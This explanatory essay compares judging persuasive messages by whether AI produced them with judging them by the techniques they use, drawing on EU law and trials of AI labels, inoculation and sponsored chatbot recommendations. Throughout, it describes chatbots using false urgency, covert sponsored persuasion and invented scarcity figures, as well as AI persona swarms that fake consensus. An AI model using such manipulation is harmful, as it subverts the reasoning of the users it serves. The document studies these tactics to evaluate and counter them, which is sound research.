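# Judging AI persuasion by its techniques rather than by its origin

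## Two ways to judge a persuasive message

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write advertisements, answer customers and argue about politics, sometimes at length and with people who only wanted information. Anyone who wants to protect the public from unfair persuasion can identify it in two broad ways. The first is by origin, which is whether a human or an AI system produced the message. The second is by technique, which is a describable way of influencing someone, such as false urgency or a guilt appeal. The two approaches can lead to different judgments of the same words.

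Suppose a company sells burglar alarms and keeps a list of installation dates. When two customers hesitate over the price, a human salesperson writes to one of them, "Only two places left, and your family will pay if you wait." The company's chatbot sends the other customer the same message, word for word.

An origin test depends on whether a machine produced the line. The chatbot's customer was dealing with a machine and arguably should know it. The salesperson's message passes the test. Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains a rule of this kind. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the article's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and they require a chatbot's provider to make sure that users know they are talking to an AI system. The alarm company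 could put a label at the top of the chat window and still send the same line underneath it.

A technique test treats the two messages alike, but it needs facts that the words don't contain, such as how many places are actually left. If there are two, the line tells the customer something useful, but if there are forty, it is false urgency whoever typed it. In *Fake urgency cues*, Competition Bureau Canada uses almost the same example, "Only 2 left in stock", and makes the same distinction between true cues, which help buyers, and false ones, which deceive them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes the same view of "Only 5 left" in *Urgency and price reduction claims* (2023).

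The second half of the line is harder to judge than the scarcity claim, which can be checked against the booking list. Whether "your family will pay" is fair depends on how much the risk of a burglary grows over a week's delay, and on whether guilt has any bearing on the decision. A parent who wants to compare two quotes has very little reason to feel uneasy, though one who has left a broken back door unrepaired for months may have some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists the guilt trip among the everyday tactics that people call manipulative, but allows that inducing guilt may not be manipulation when the other person is about to do something seriously immoral.

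Consumer law has long judged sales messages by their technique. The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) lists in an annex the commercial practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Traders may not rush buyers by falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. They also may not materially misstate the danger to the buyer's family if the buyer declines, or say that the trader's job depends on the sale. The British list now has 32 entries. *Unfair commercial practices*, which explains the list with examples, illustrates the family-danger entry with a seller of video door-entry systems who exaggerates the number of muggings in the street. A trader is unlikely to get into trouble for a deadline that is true and not otherwise misleading.

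### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion includes both fair and unfair influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, divides it by how it works on the person. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. For example, an alarm company might send a household the police's burglary figures for its street along with a price. Manipulation gets around the person's reasoning or weakens it, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts.

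Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. Telling a customer that two places are left when forty are free is deception. A seller who really does have two places left can still manipulate the customer without saying anything false, by spending ten minutes asking what sort of father would wait until tomorrow to decide.

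Coercion changes a person's options. The threat "Sign today or we switch off the alarm you already have" makes refusing worse for the customer, who may be reasoning perfectly well in giving in. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

These boundaries are less settled than the definitions suggest. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) records a dispute over whether deception is a kind of manipulation or manipulation a kind of deception. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation is essentially a matter of bypassing people's reason, tricking them or pressuring them. Real conversations also mix fair and unfair methods. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and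 colleagues, 2024) describes a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. It makes more sense to judge the evidence and the shaming separately than to give the coach a single verdict.

The definitions all describe a process, regardless of who or what carries it out. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) even applies them to cases where both parties are AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). In these cases, deception means giving the target false information to base its decision on, and coercion means threatening penalties and attaching them to the target's options.

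Defining manipulation by process also separates two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by subverting someone's reasoning, and outcome harm is the damage that follows if the attempt succeeds. A customer who sees through the false scarcity and closes the chat has lost no money, but someone still tried to trick him. Harmful outcomes can also occur without manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a person who is persuaded by good reasons and gives a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

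### Who wrote it, who is behind it, how it works

Talk of "AI manipulation" often conflates a message's origin, its technique, and its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it is meant to persuade. Each can change while the others stay the same. If the salesperson reads out a script that the chatbot wrote, a human is speaking a machine's words, but the principal is still the company and the technique is still false urgency. If a fraudster sets up a copy of the chatbot, the origin and technique stay the same, but the principal is now the fraudster, who will never deliver an alarm.

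*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest real case of the three diverging, which it calls cyborg propaganda. A campaign's organisers send an instruction through an app, such as a request to oppose a tax bill. A language model turns it into thousands of different posts, each fitted to one participant's background and writing style, and the participants publish them from their own verified accounts. A real person did post each message, but readers wrongly assume that all these people formed their opinion independently. Kunst and colleagues argue that rules that separate humans from bots can't cover this arrangement, because a citizen approves every post.

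A message's origin may need more than a single "human" or "AI" label. *D2C-Routing* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated text, separates the origin of a document's content from the origin of its wording, which gives four combinations. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) sorts 36,427 documents in a similar way. People supplied both the ideas and the wording of 11,689, and AI supplied both for 16,149. In another 8,539 an AI wrote up a person's ideas, and in 50 a person wrote up an AI's. A single label would leave out an important part of the origin of these last 8,589 documents. The documents come from 24 existing datasets, so the proportions reflect what researchers chose to collect and are weak evidence of how people write in general.

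Lawmakers can target a message's origin, its principal or its technique. Article 50 targets origin. Regulation (EU) 2024/900, on political advertising, targets the principal. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) points out that this regulation requires political advertisers to identify their advertisements as such and name the sponsor, but doesn't govern chatbots. The consumer-law annexes mostly target technique, though they also forbid a trader to pose as an ordinary consumer, which concerns the principal.

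Some rules consider both technique and origin. The AI Act bans AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* sets out these conditions for German firms. The ban doesn't cover the salesperson's version of the alarm line, however dishonest it is, and probably doesn't cover the chatbot's version either unless the harm is serious.

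Under British guidance, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is as responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, and the same rules apply to both. Origin still matters, though, because the business should disclose that it is using AI if knowing this might affect customers' decisions.

### What hangs on the choice

Someone protecting the public can, roughly, either label machines or teach and warn people about tricks. A label takes little effort to read, but a customer who learns that she is talking to a chatbot still doesn't know how many places are left. A customer who has learned to recognise false urgency might ask for proof or wait a day. But she still can't see the company's booking list, and she may dismiss a true warning that places are running out as a trick.

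A rule based on origin is short to state, but when people and machines write a message together, the drafter must decide how much machine help makes it count as AI-written. A rule based on techniques must list them and set conditions for each, like the word "falsely" in the ban on rushed offers. It also needs investigators who can check those conditions, for instance by demanding the booking records.

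Origin is mostly irrelevant when testing a model, because every reply comes from a machine. A tester who wants to know whether one model is more manipulative than another has to look at what the replies do. Akbulut and colleagues count how often a model uses manipulative cues, which they call its propensity, and separately measure how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour, which they call its efficacy. Testers can still check one thing related to origin, whether a model discloses that it is an AI when a user asks. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, presents an evaluation of this.

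The case for judging a message by its technique is that the same trick does the same harm whoever uses it. A family that buys an alarm under false pressure loses the same amount of money whether a person or a chatbot applied the pressure. Judging by origin also groups honest chatbots with lying ones and overlooks lying salespeople. It gets harder to do as people and machines share the work. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of risks in Africa, finds that the most plausible near-term threat comes from hybrids, which combine AI's volume and adaptability with human credibility and cultural knowledge.

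The case for judging a message by its origin starts from what a machine can do that a salesperson, who handles a few conversations at a time, can't. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that an AI system can adjust its approach to each reply and work in steps too small to notice over a long exchange, in more conversations than people can review. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe one operator running thousands of AI personas around the clock to make an opinion look popular. Any single post might contain no trick, because the falsehood lies in the apparent agreement. They want platforms to look for inauthentic and coordinated accounts and leave the content of posts alone, partly so that nobody has to judge what is true.

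People may also have a right to know what they are talking to, even if it doesn't mislead them about anything else. Gausen and colleagues warn that people who don't know may give away sensitive information, trust advice too readily or fall for fraud, and that constant doubt about who is calling or texting reduces trust in calls and texts generally. The AI Act's reason is narrower. Its recital 132, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 132*, refers to the risk of impersonation or deception. A defender of the technique test can address that risk by adding "passing a machine off as a person" to the list of deceptive techniques. Scale is harder to address because it isn't a property of any one message.

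### How to read a randomised trial

Researchers usually run randomised trials to test whether labels protect people, and whether lessons about techniques do. In these trials, chance decides who gets which treatment. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people and ask each how likely they are to buy an alarm, on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone then sees the chatbot's sales line and answers the question again. A computer randomly picks half of them to see a label saying that the message comes from an AI. The other half, the control group, see no label.

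The control group is needed because answers can change for reasons unrelated to the label. The sales line has its own effect, and people sometimes answer differently just because they are asked twice. If average willingness to buy rises by 8 points without the label and by 5 with it (invented figures), the label's effect is the difference between the groups, a reduction of 3 points. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the groups should be alike on average in age, caution, income and every other trait, measured or not, so the label is the likely cause of the difference.

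Trials use different scales, which makes raw points hard to compare. Researchers therefore often report a standardised effect size, usually written *d*:

*d* = (average in the treated group − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If it is 15 points here, *d* is −3 ÷ 15, or −0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though a small shift can matter a lot when a chatbot talks to millions of people.

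Any such figure is uncertain, because another 1,000 people would have given a slightly different answer. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, here from about −4.9 to −1.1 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true difference. An interval that includes zero means that the trial has not shown an effect, which is weaker than showing that there is none. To support the stronger claim, researchers run an equivalence test, in which they name the smallest difference that would matter, ideally before collecting data, and check whether the trial rules out a difference that large or larger. Many also preregister their trials by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, so that they can't pick the most flattering comparison afterwards.

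The effect an experiment measures depends on what its control group did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot and varied only the disclosure. The control group got no disclosure, another group saw an AI label, and the rest saw the label along with the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions. Their comparisons therefore measure the effect of disclosure. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group did not use the chatbot and instead read information cards that also favoured one side. A difference there measures what the conversation adds to reading slanted material, which is less than the chatbot's full influence on someone who would otherwise have read nothing.

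## What happens when people are told a message comes from AI

Organisations have four main tools for telling people that a machine produced something. A label is a visible notice on a message, picture or video. Self-disclosure is a chatbot's own statement that it is an AI, at the start of a conversation or when a user asks. A watermark is a pattern hidden in an image's pixels or a text's choice of words, which readers don't notice but software can look for. Content credentials are signed records attached to a file that list the tools and edits used to make it. Labels and self-disclosure reach people directly, but watermarks and credentials help only if a platform or browser checks for them and shows a notice, and the checks can fail.

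### What European law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act sets transparency duties for providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must tell people that they are talking to a chatbot unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and must say when AI wrote or altered a text that they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest.

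The duty to label text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the content and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written column on tax policy without a label if an editor has assessed its claims. A spell-check isn't enough, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. According to the same page, the chatbot duty covers only direct contact between the system and a person, so a salesperson who reads out a chatbot's script doesn't have to mention the chatbot. The alarm company's AI-written advertisements probably don't need a visible label either, because their purpose is to sell.

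Systems already on the market when Article 50 took effect in August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its Claude models.

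The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes how providers can mark AI-generated content and how deployers can label it, and offers an optional EU icon. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the law. As of 18 November 2026, the Commission listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The code doesn't cover the duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine, so chatbot providers decide for themselves how to do this.

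The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation" as a benefit of knowing that content comes from AI. Two similar labelling bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 did not pass, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. Whether labels reduce manipulation depends on how people react to them, which researchers can test.

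### Does an AI label make a message less persuasive?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rated it again. The four policies concerned geoengineering, importing medicines, paying college athletes and the legal liability of social media platforms. The researchers chose subjects on which few people had firm views, so that the messages had a good chance of persuading people.

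OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message. The researchers told one group that the author was an expert AI model, told another that it was a human policy expert, and told the third nothing about the author. In the AI group, 94.6% of people believed the label, as did 89.3% in the human-expert group. Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to the size of the increase.

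| Comparison | Difference in final support (points) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human-expert label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label against human-expert label, without people who disbelieved their label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |
| AI label against human-expert label, older participants | −3.13 | −5.80 to −0.46 |

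The comparison with no label matters most for policy, because human-written text would normally stay unlabelled under a labelling law. In that comparison, the interval makes it unlikely that the AI label reduced support by more than about 1.7 points, which is 18% of the average shift. Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to detect a 3-point difference. Both main comparisons rule out a reduction that large, although the comparison with the human expert only just does. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that any effect is small.

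A larger effect is still possible in some groups. When the researchers left out people who disbelieved their label, the interval extended to a reduction of 3.74 points, more than a third of the average shift. This result is less secure because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways. Older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human-expert one. But age was one of five characteristics the researchers examined, and the result only narrowly passed their correction for multiple tests (p = .044; the usual threshold is .05), so another trial would need to confirm it.

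The label in this experiment also described the AI as an expert, which a legal notice wouldn't do. The messages were mostly fair, since the researchers had asked for evidence and expert endorsement and had corrected factual errors. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that people may find logical, factual writing credible whoever produced it. If the label had worked, it would have made people discount reasonable arguments. Researchers need to test misleading messages to find out whether knowing the origin protects anyone.

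### Teaching people to distrust AI

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested how 1,223 Americans responded to articles labelled as written by a person or by AI. The researchers used ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model when the study appeared, to write one-sided articles in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Some participants saw the byline "Alex Kennedy" and others saw "ChatGPT", while a control group read harmless text. Everyone then rated their agreement with statements about the theory, which measured how far they relied on the misleading article, and answered separate questions about their trust in AI-generated information.

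The articles influenced people under both bylines, with no significant difference between them. In the first experiment, with 603 people, one group read a 174-word passage before the article about why AI systems produce biased or false text. This is source-focused inoculation, which gives people reasons to distrust a source before they see its message. The passage lowered their trust in AI but not their reliance on the article. In a Bayesian test, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, the results were almost six times as likely if the passage had no effect on reliance than if it had one. ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes, shown to another group, had no significant effect on trust or reliance.

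For the second experiment, with 620 people, the researchers wrote a stronger inoculation. The new article cited invented experts and statistics, and the inoculation warned that AI tools make up studies, quotes and figures. This partly taught people to recognise a technique, although it presented fabrication as a weakness of AI. Trust in AI fell again. Reliance on the article fell by a standardised 0.25, which was not statistically significant (p = .071). With roughly 100 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from about zero to about 0.5, so a modest benefit is still quite possible.

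Debunking, or correcting a message after people have read it, significantly reduced reliance on the article, by a standardised 0.36. The 77-word correction told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. People who received both the inoculation and the debunking relied on the article less than those who received only one, and their answers were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's.

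The difference between debunking alone and inoculation alone was not significant (p = .41), so the experiment doesn't establish that correcting the content works while discrediting the source doesn't. Combining the two did work, which suggests that distrust of the source can help when people also learn what is wrong with the message. Spearing and colleagues think the inoculated readers were suspicious but knew too little economics to find the flaws.

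Both experiments covered a single topic, and neither included technique-based inoculation, which teaches people to recognise a method of misleading, so they don't show whether it would have worked better. Debunking requires someone to read and check the message first. A fact-checker can do that for a published article, but rarely for a private conversation with a chatbot.

### When labels change what people think of a message

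Labels sometimes change how people rate a message. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight health posts in the style of Weibo, a social media platform. GPT-4 wrote four accurate posts and four that repeated rumours an official debunking site had refuted. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice saying that software had detected it as AI-generated.

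The label lowered the credibility ratings of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised those of the false ones. People who disliked AI lowered their ratings of the accurate posts even more. The label therefore made people worse at telling accurate posts from false ones, which is the opposite of what its supporters intend.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the notice made false claims look more objective because people associate machines with impartial facts, and that favourable attitudes to AI in China may have strengthened this effect. A simpler possibility is that the notice made people less sure of their own judgement, which would move their ratings towards the middle of the scale. Both changes were in that direction, since the researchers had used a pretest to pick accurate posts rated above 3.5 and false ones rated between 1.5 and 2.5. The experiment can't distinguish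 between the two explanations.

Labels can also reduce what people learn from an honest message. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which disclosing AI use at the start of a public health message lowered its credibility, and people retained 17% less of the information. But when AI use was not disclosed and people discovered it afterwards, they considered the source much less trustworthy and less transparent.

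These results need not contradict those of Gallegos and colleagues, because credibility ratings and changes of attitude measure different things. A credibility rating reflects how reliable a message seems, which depends partly on who wrote it. People's beliefs about the subject depend more on which arguments they remember and whether they have any reason to reject them. A customer might trust a chatbot's burglary statistics less after seeing an AI label, and still come away more worried about burglary because she has no other figures. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, likewise found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that.

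A drop of 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 5% of the scale's range. If persuasion fell by the same proportion, the 9.74-point shift in the American trial would shrink by about half a point, which is far too little for a trial of that size to detect. So labels may well make messages slightly less persuasive. But researchers should measure attitudes as well as credibility, because they can't assume that a change in credibility will change attitudes.

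### Learning how a language model works

The best evidence that knowing about AI can protect people comes from teaching them how language models work. Labels had not reliably reduced AI's influence, and neither had warnings about a biased writing assistant, so Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried this approach in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. In their 15-minute game, LLMimic, players take the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally pick whichever of two acceptable answers earns the higher reward.

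The trial had 274 American participants. About half played the game and the others watched a video on the history of AI. Each then dealt with one of three AI agents. One asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and one recommended hotels and tagged some of them "Featured". The researchers asked participants to treat the requests as real but told them they would not lose any actual money.

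The game cut the odds of being persuaded (the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded) by 42%. In the control group, 32.4% of those who met the agent with no cause agreed to pay. A 42% cut in the odds would bring that down to about 22%, a fall of about a third rather than 42%. That would still be useful protection from 15 minutes of teaching, and the control group had also learned something about AI and its limitations.

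The result is fragile, however, because its p-value was .045, just under the usual threshold, and the confidence interval runs from a 4% cut in the odds to a 65% cut. It is also unclear which part of the lesson worked, since the game taught players about persuasion techniques as well as about AI. It included examples of manipulative language, had players produce persuasive messages about losing weight, and demonstrated how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

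Fan and colleagues looked for an explanation for the difference in their survey data and didn't find one. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so it can't explain the difference. Players reported better knowledge of AI than the control group, but people with higher scores were no less likely to be persuaded. This is only weak evidence against the idea that understanding AI protected people, because people's ratings of their own knowledge may be a poor measure of what they know. A trial that compared LLMimic with a version without its material on persuasion would test the idea much better.

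The players also became harder to persuade in general. Success rates fell for the charity and the hotel recommendations as well as for the agent with no cause, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may not help people separate honest requests from manipulative ones. There are hints that it does, because among people who agreed to pay, players gave the charity more than the control group did ($71.81 on average, against $62.45) and the other agent less ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the game changed who refused, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

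### What a label is good for

Labels do inform people. In the American policy trial, 94.6% of participants who saw the AI label believed that an AI had written the message, compared with only 31% of those who saw no label. In Long's experiment, people did not suspect that a professional-looking message came from AI unless someone told them. Knowing this is useful to a customer who would rather speak to a person or who doesn't want to give a machine her address. An honest organisation also has reason to disclose its use of AI early, because people trust it less if they find out later.

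People can't rely on a label to protect them from being misled. Readers of the economics article were no less misled when they knew that ChatGPT had written it, and the notice on the Chinese health posts made false claims more believable. A regulator can reasonably require labels because people want to know whether a message comes from AI. To stop people from acting on false or manipulative messages, the regulator needs another measure that addresses their content.

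## How people recognise persuasion and respond to it

Researchers use the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people believe about persuaders' aims and tactics and about how to respond to them. People gain some of it from experience, such as buying a car or haggling in a market, and lessons and warnings about manipulation are meant to add to it. These help only if people use the knowledge while someone is trying to persuade them, and experiments with salespeople and shopping chatbots show that people often don't.

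### The persuasion knowledge model

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, describe persuasion as an encounter between a persuader, or agent, and a target. Both have their own aims, and the target draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the subject. For someone being sold a burglar alarm, it includes burglary rates and what an alarm should cost. Agent knowledge is about the persuader, such as whether the salesperson earns commission. Persuasion knowledge includes which tactics work, which are acceptable and how to respond to them.

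When an alarm salesperson falsely claims that only two installation slots are left, a customer might realise the claim is false if she knows that alarm firms are rarely busy in February, that the same salesperson told her sister this last year, or that sellers often invent shortages.

Friestad and Wright call the model's central event a change of meaning. Suppose the salesperson asks a customer whether she has children. She takes it as small talk and answers. Ten minutes later he brings up the children's safety, and it occurs to her that he asked so that he could use the answer. The question now means something different to her. She may go back over the conversation, wonder whether his compliment about her garden was a tactic too, and think less of him and his company. Next time she will probably recognise the tactic as soon as she hears the question.

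Friestad and Wright call her response coping. People cope by pursuing their own goals. If she came to buy an alarm, she might ignore the remark about her children and bargain over the price. She might also accept the remark, because she came for the children's safety. In their model, buying the alarm does not necessarily mean she failed to cope.

The model includes knowledge of the persuader, so it does not support judging messages by technique alone. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) also defines persuasion knowledge to include both common marketing tactics and what marketers hope to accomplish with them. A message's origin is relevant too, since "this is a chatbot" is a fact about the persuader. But knowing this is usually less useful than knowing the interests of whoever the chatbot represents, for example, whether the company earns more when a customer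 picks the most expensive alarm.

### What experiments on flattery found

In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) studied when people suspect a salesperson's motives. They compared people in the customer's position, who were focused on the sale, with observers who had no other task. The salesperson flattered the customer either before the purchase, when the motive was easy to see, or afterwards, when it was less obvious.

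When the salesperson flattered customers before the purchase, both customers and observers judged the salesperson less sincere. When the flattery came afterwards, customers were less likely than observers to suspect a motive. Campbell and Kirmani's explanation is that people form a first impression automatically, but correcting it for a hidden motive takes mental effort that a busy person may not have available. Getting customers to think about hidden motives beforehand made them more suspicious even when they were busy.

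According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, only reminders about motives had this effect, and reminders about persuasion tactics in general did not. This casts some doubt on whether teaching people techniques alone would protect them. A customer can know that sellers flatter people and still not wonder why this one is flattering her. But a brief reminder is much weaker than a proper lesson, so the result doesn't show that lessons fail.

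The difference between customers and observers also matters when reviewers judge chatbot conversations from transcripts. A reviewer can read slowly and is looking for tricks, while the user was busy asking questions, comparing products and typing. Manipulation that looks obvious to the reviewer may have been hard for the user to notice.

Some people become suspicious more quickly than others. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compares people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on making gains. Those focused on avoiding losses rated brands lower than the other group did when there were some signs of manipulative intent. The difference disappeared when the intent was very obvious or not noticeable, and when the researchers had made everyone suspicious beforehand.

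Suspicion can also be mistaken. In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main found that people sensibly discounted compliments they received before buying, but reacted more negatively than the situation warranted to compliments after buying, when the clerk had less to gain. Main calls this the sinister attribution error. UBC News describes related experiments by Main and two colleagues, in which clerks at a campus kiosk flattered students who were buying sunglasses. Main's finding is compatible with Campbell and Kirmani's, because busy customers can be less suspicious than observers and still more suspicious than they should be.

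Recognising a tactic can increase trust. In four consumer studies, thinking about a seller's tactic made the seller seem more credible if the tactic was credible. For example, a customer who wonders why an alarm company is offering her the phone numbers of ten previous customers might conclude that a bad company wouldn't risk letting her call them.

People can judge persuasion correctly and still be influenced by it. In experiments described by HKUST (2010), a university in Hong Kong, people read a leaflet in which a shop flattered its customers. Their considered opinion took the shop's obvious motive into account, but their gut reaction remained more favourable. The researchers then offered people a coupon for either the flattering shop or one that hadn't flattered them, and found that the gut reaction affected behaviour.

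### The steps from noticing to acting

These experiments suggest that someone who resists manipulation deliberately has to complete five steps. For the alarm customer, they would be:

1. **Notice the attempt.** She realises that the message is meant to influence her decision.
2. **Identify the technique.** She recognises a claim of scarcity that may be false.
3. **Judge whether it is unfair.** She considers whether the places really are running out.
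4. **Have a way to respond.** She can ask for proof, call another company or wait a day.
5. **Act.** She does one of these things before she signs.

Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers often failed to notice a motive, while Main's customers noticed one but misjudged it. The readers of the leaflet judged the flattery correctly, but it still influenced them.

Small losses at each step produce a large loss overall. If 80% of people who reached each step completed it (an invented figure), only about 33% (0.8⁵) would complete all five. A lesson that raised the completion rate for the second step to 95% would raise the total only to about 39%. A trial that measures only how well people recognise techniques therefore can't establish how well they will resist them. People who believe that sales talk works only on others may not take even the first step, because they see no need for it.

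People can sometimes resist persuasion without completing the steps, as they may just follow a warning or dislike the product. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which one kind of live warning changed people's choices without making them better at pointing out manipulation.

### A model for persuasive chatbots

Nielsen, Bellger and Siems note that Friestad and Wright's typical examples were television advertisements and conversations with salespeople. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) proposes a new version, the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, for chatbots, avatars and robots that run on generative AI.

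Their model starts with three kinds of information available to the system. Self-knowledge covers the role and personality set out in its instructions, user-knowledge covers the person it is talking to, and context-knowledge covers the subject, the setting and persuasion tactics. This information shapes what the system says and how it says it. The response then affects the user's attitudes to the message and to the system, and finally the user's beliefs and behaviour.

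Unlike the 1994 model, which is mainly about what the target knows, the new one is mainly about what the persuader knows, because developers can change that directly by editing a chatbot's instructions or cutting off its access to data. The user's ability to recognise persuasion becomes one of many background factors, along with culture and even room temperature. The model may therefore help a developer decide what information a chatbot should have, but it offers little guidance on how users could defend themselves.

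In a first test, 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment decisions with a chatbot based on GPT-4. They followed its recommendations more when it had information about them or about the decision. Giving the chatbot a more assertive and outgoing personality made no significant difference. The test was small and did not measure the chatbot's persuasive behaviour as a separate step, so it supports only part of the model.

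Chatbots that lacked details of the decision sometimes invented facts, which complicates the idea of making chatbots safer by giving them less information. For example, withholding a customer's personal details might make a sales chatbot less persuasive, but withholding the installation schedule could lead it to make up how many installation slots are left.

### Sponsored recommendations in a chatbot

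Sponsorship disclosure is the most familiar attempt to trigger persuasion knowledge. A "Sponsored" label reveals a commercial interest, so it concerns the principal rather than the message's origin. Regulators hope that people who see the label will realise someone wants to sell them something and weigh the message accordingly. In 2002, the US Federal Trade Commission wrote to search engines about how to avoid deceiving users with paid results. Many people still struggle to recognise advertisements on a search page, even though each one occupies its own space and people can scroll past it. A chatbot can inform and advertise in the same sentence.

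In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used a search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the displayed books to be sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

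| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
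| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and the results were similar for all five models. This fits the case for judging by technique, since people in both of these chatbot groups were talking to an AI and only the way it described the books differed.

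The warning and labels together reduced the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors in the paper give a 95% confidence interval of roughly a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase, so the labels may have helped somewhat. The researchers planned their samples to detect differences of about 10 points, and they recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison a little less secure. Even a 12-point reduction would have left nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book, so labels offer limited protection at best.

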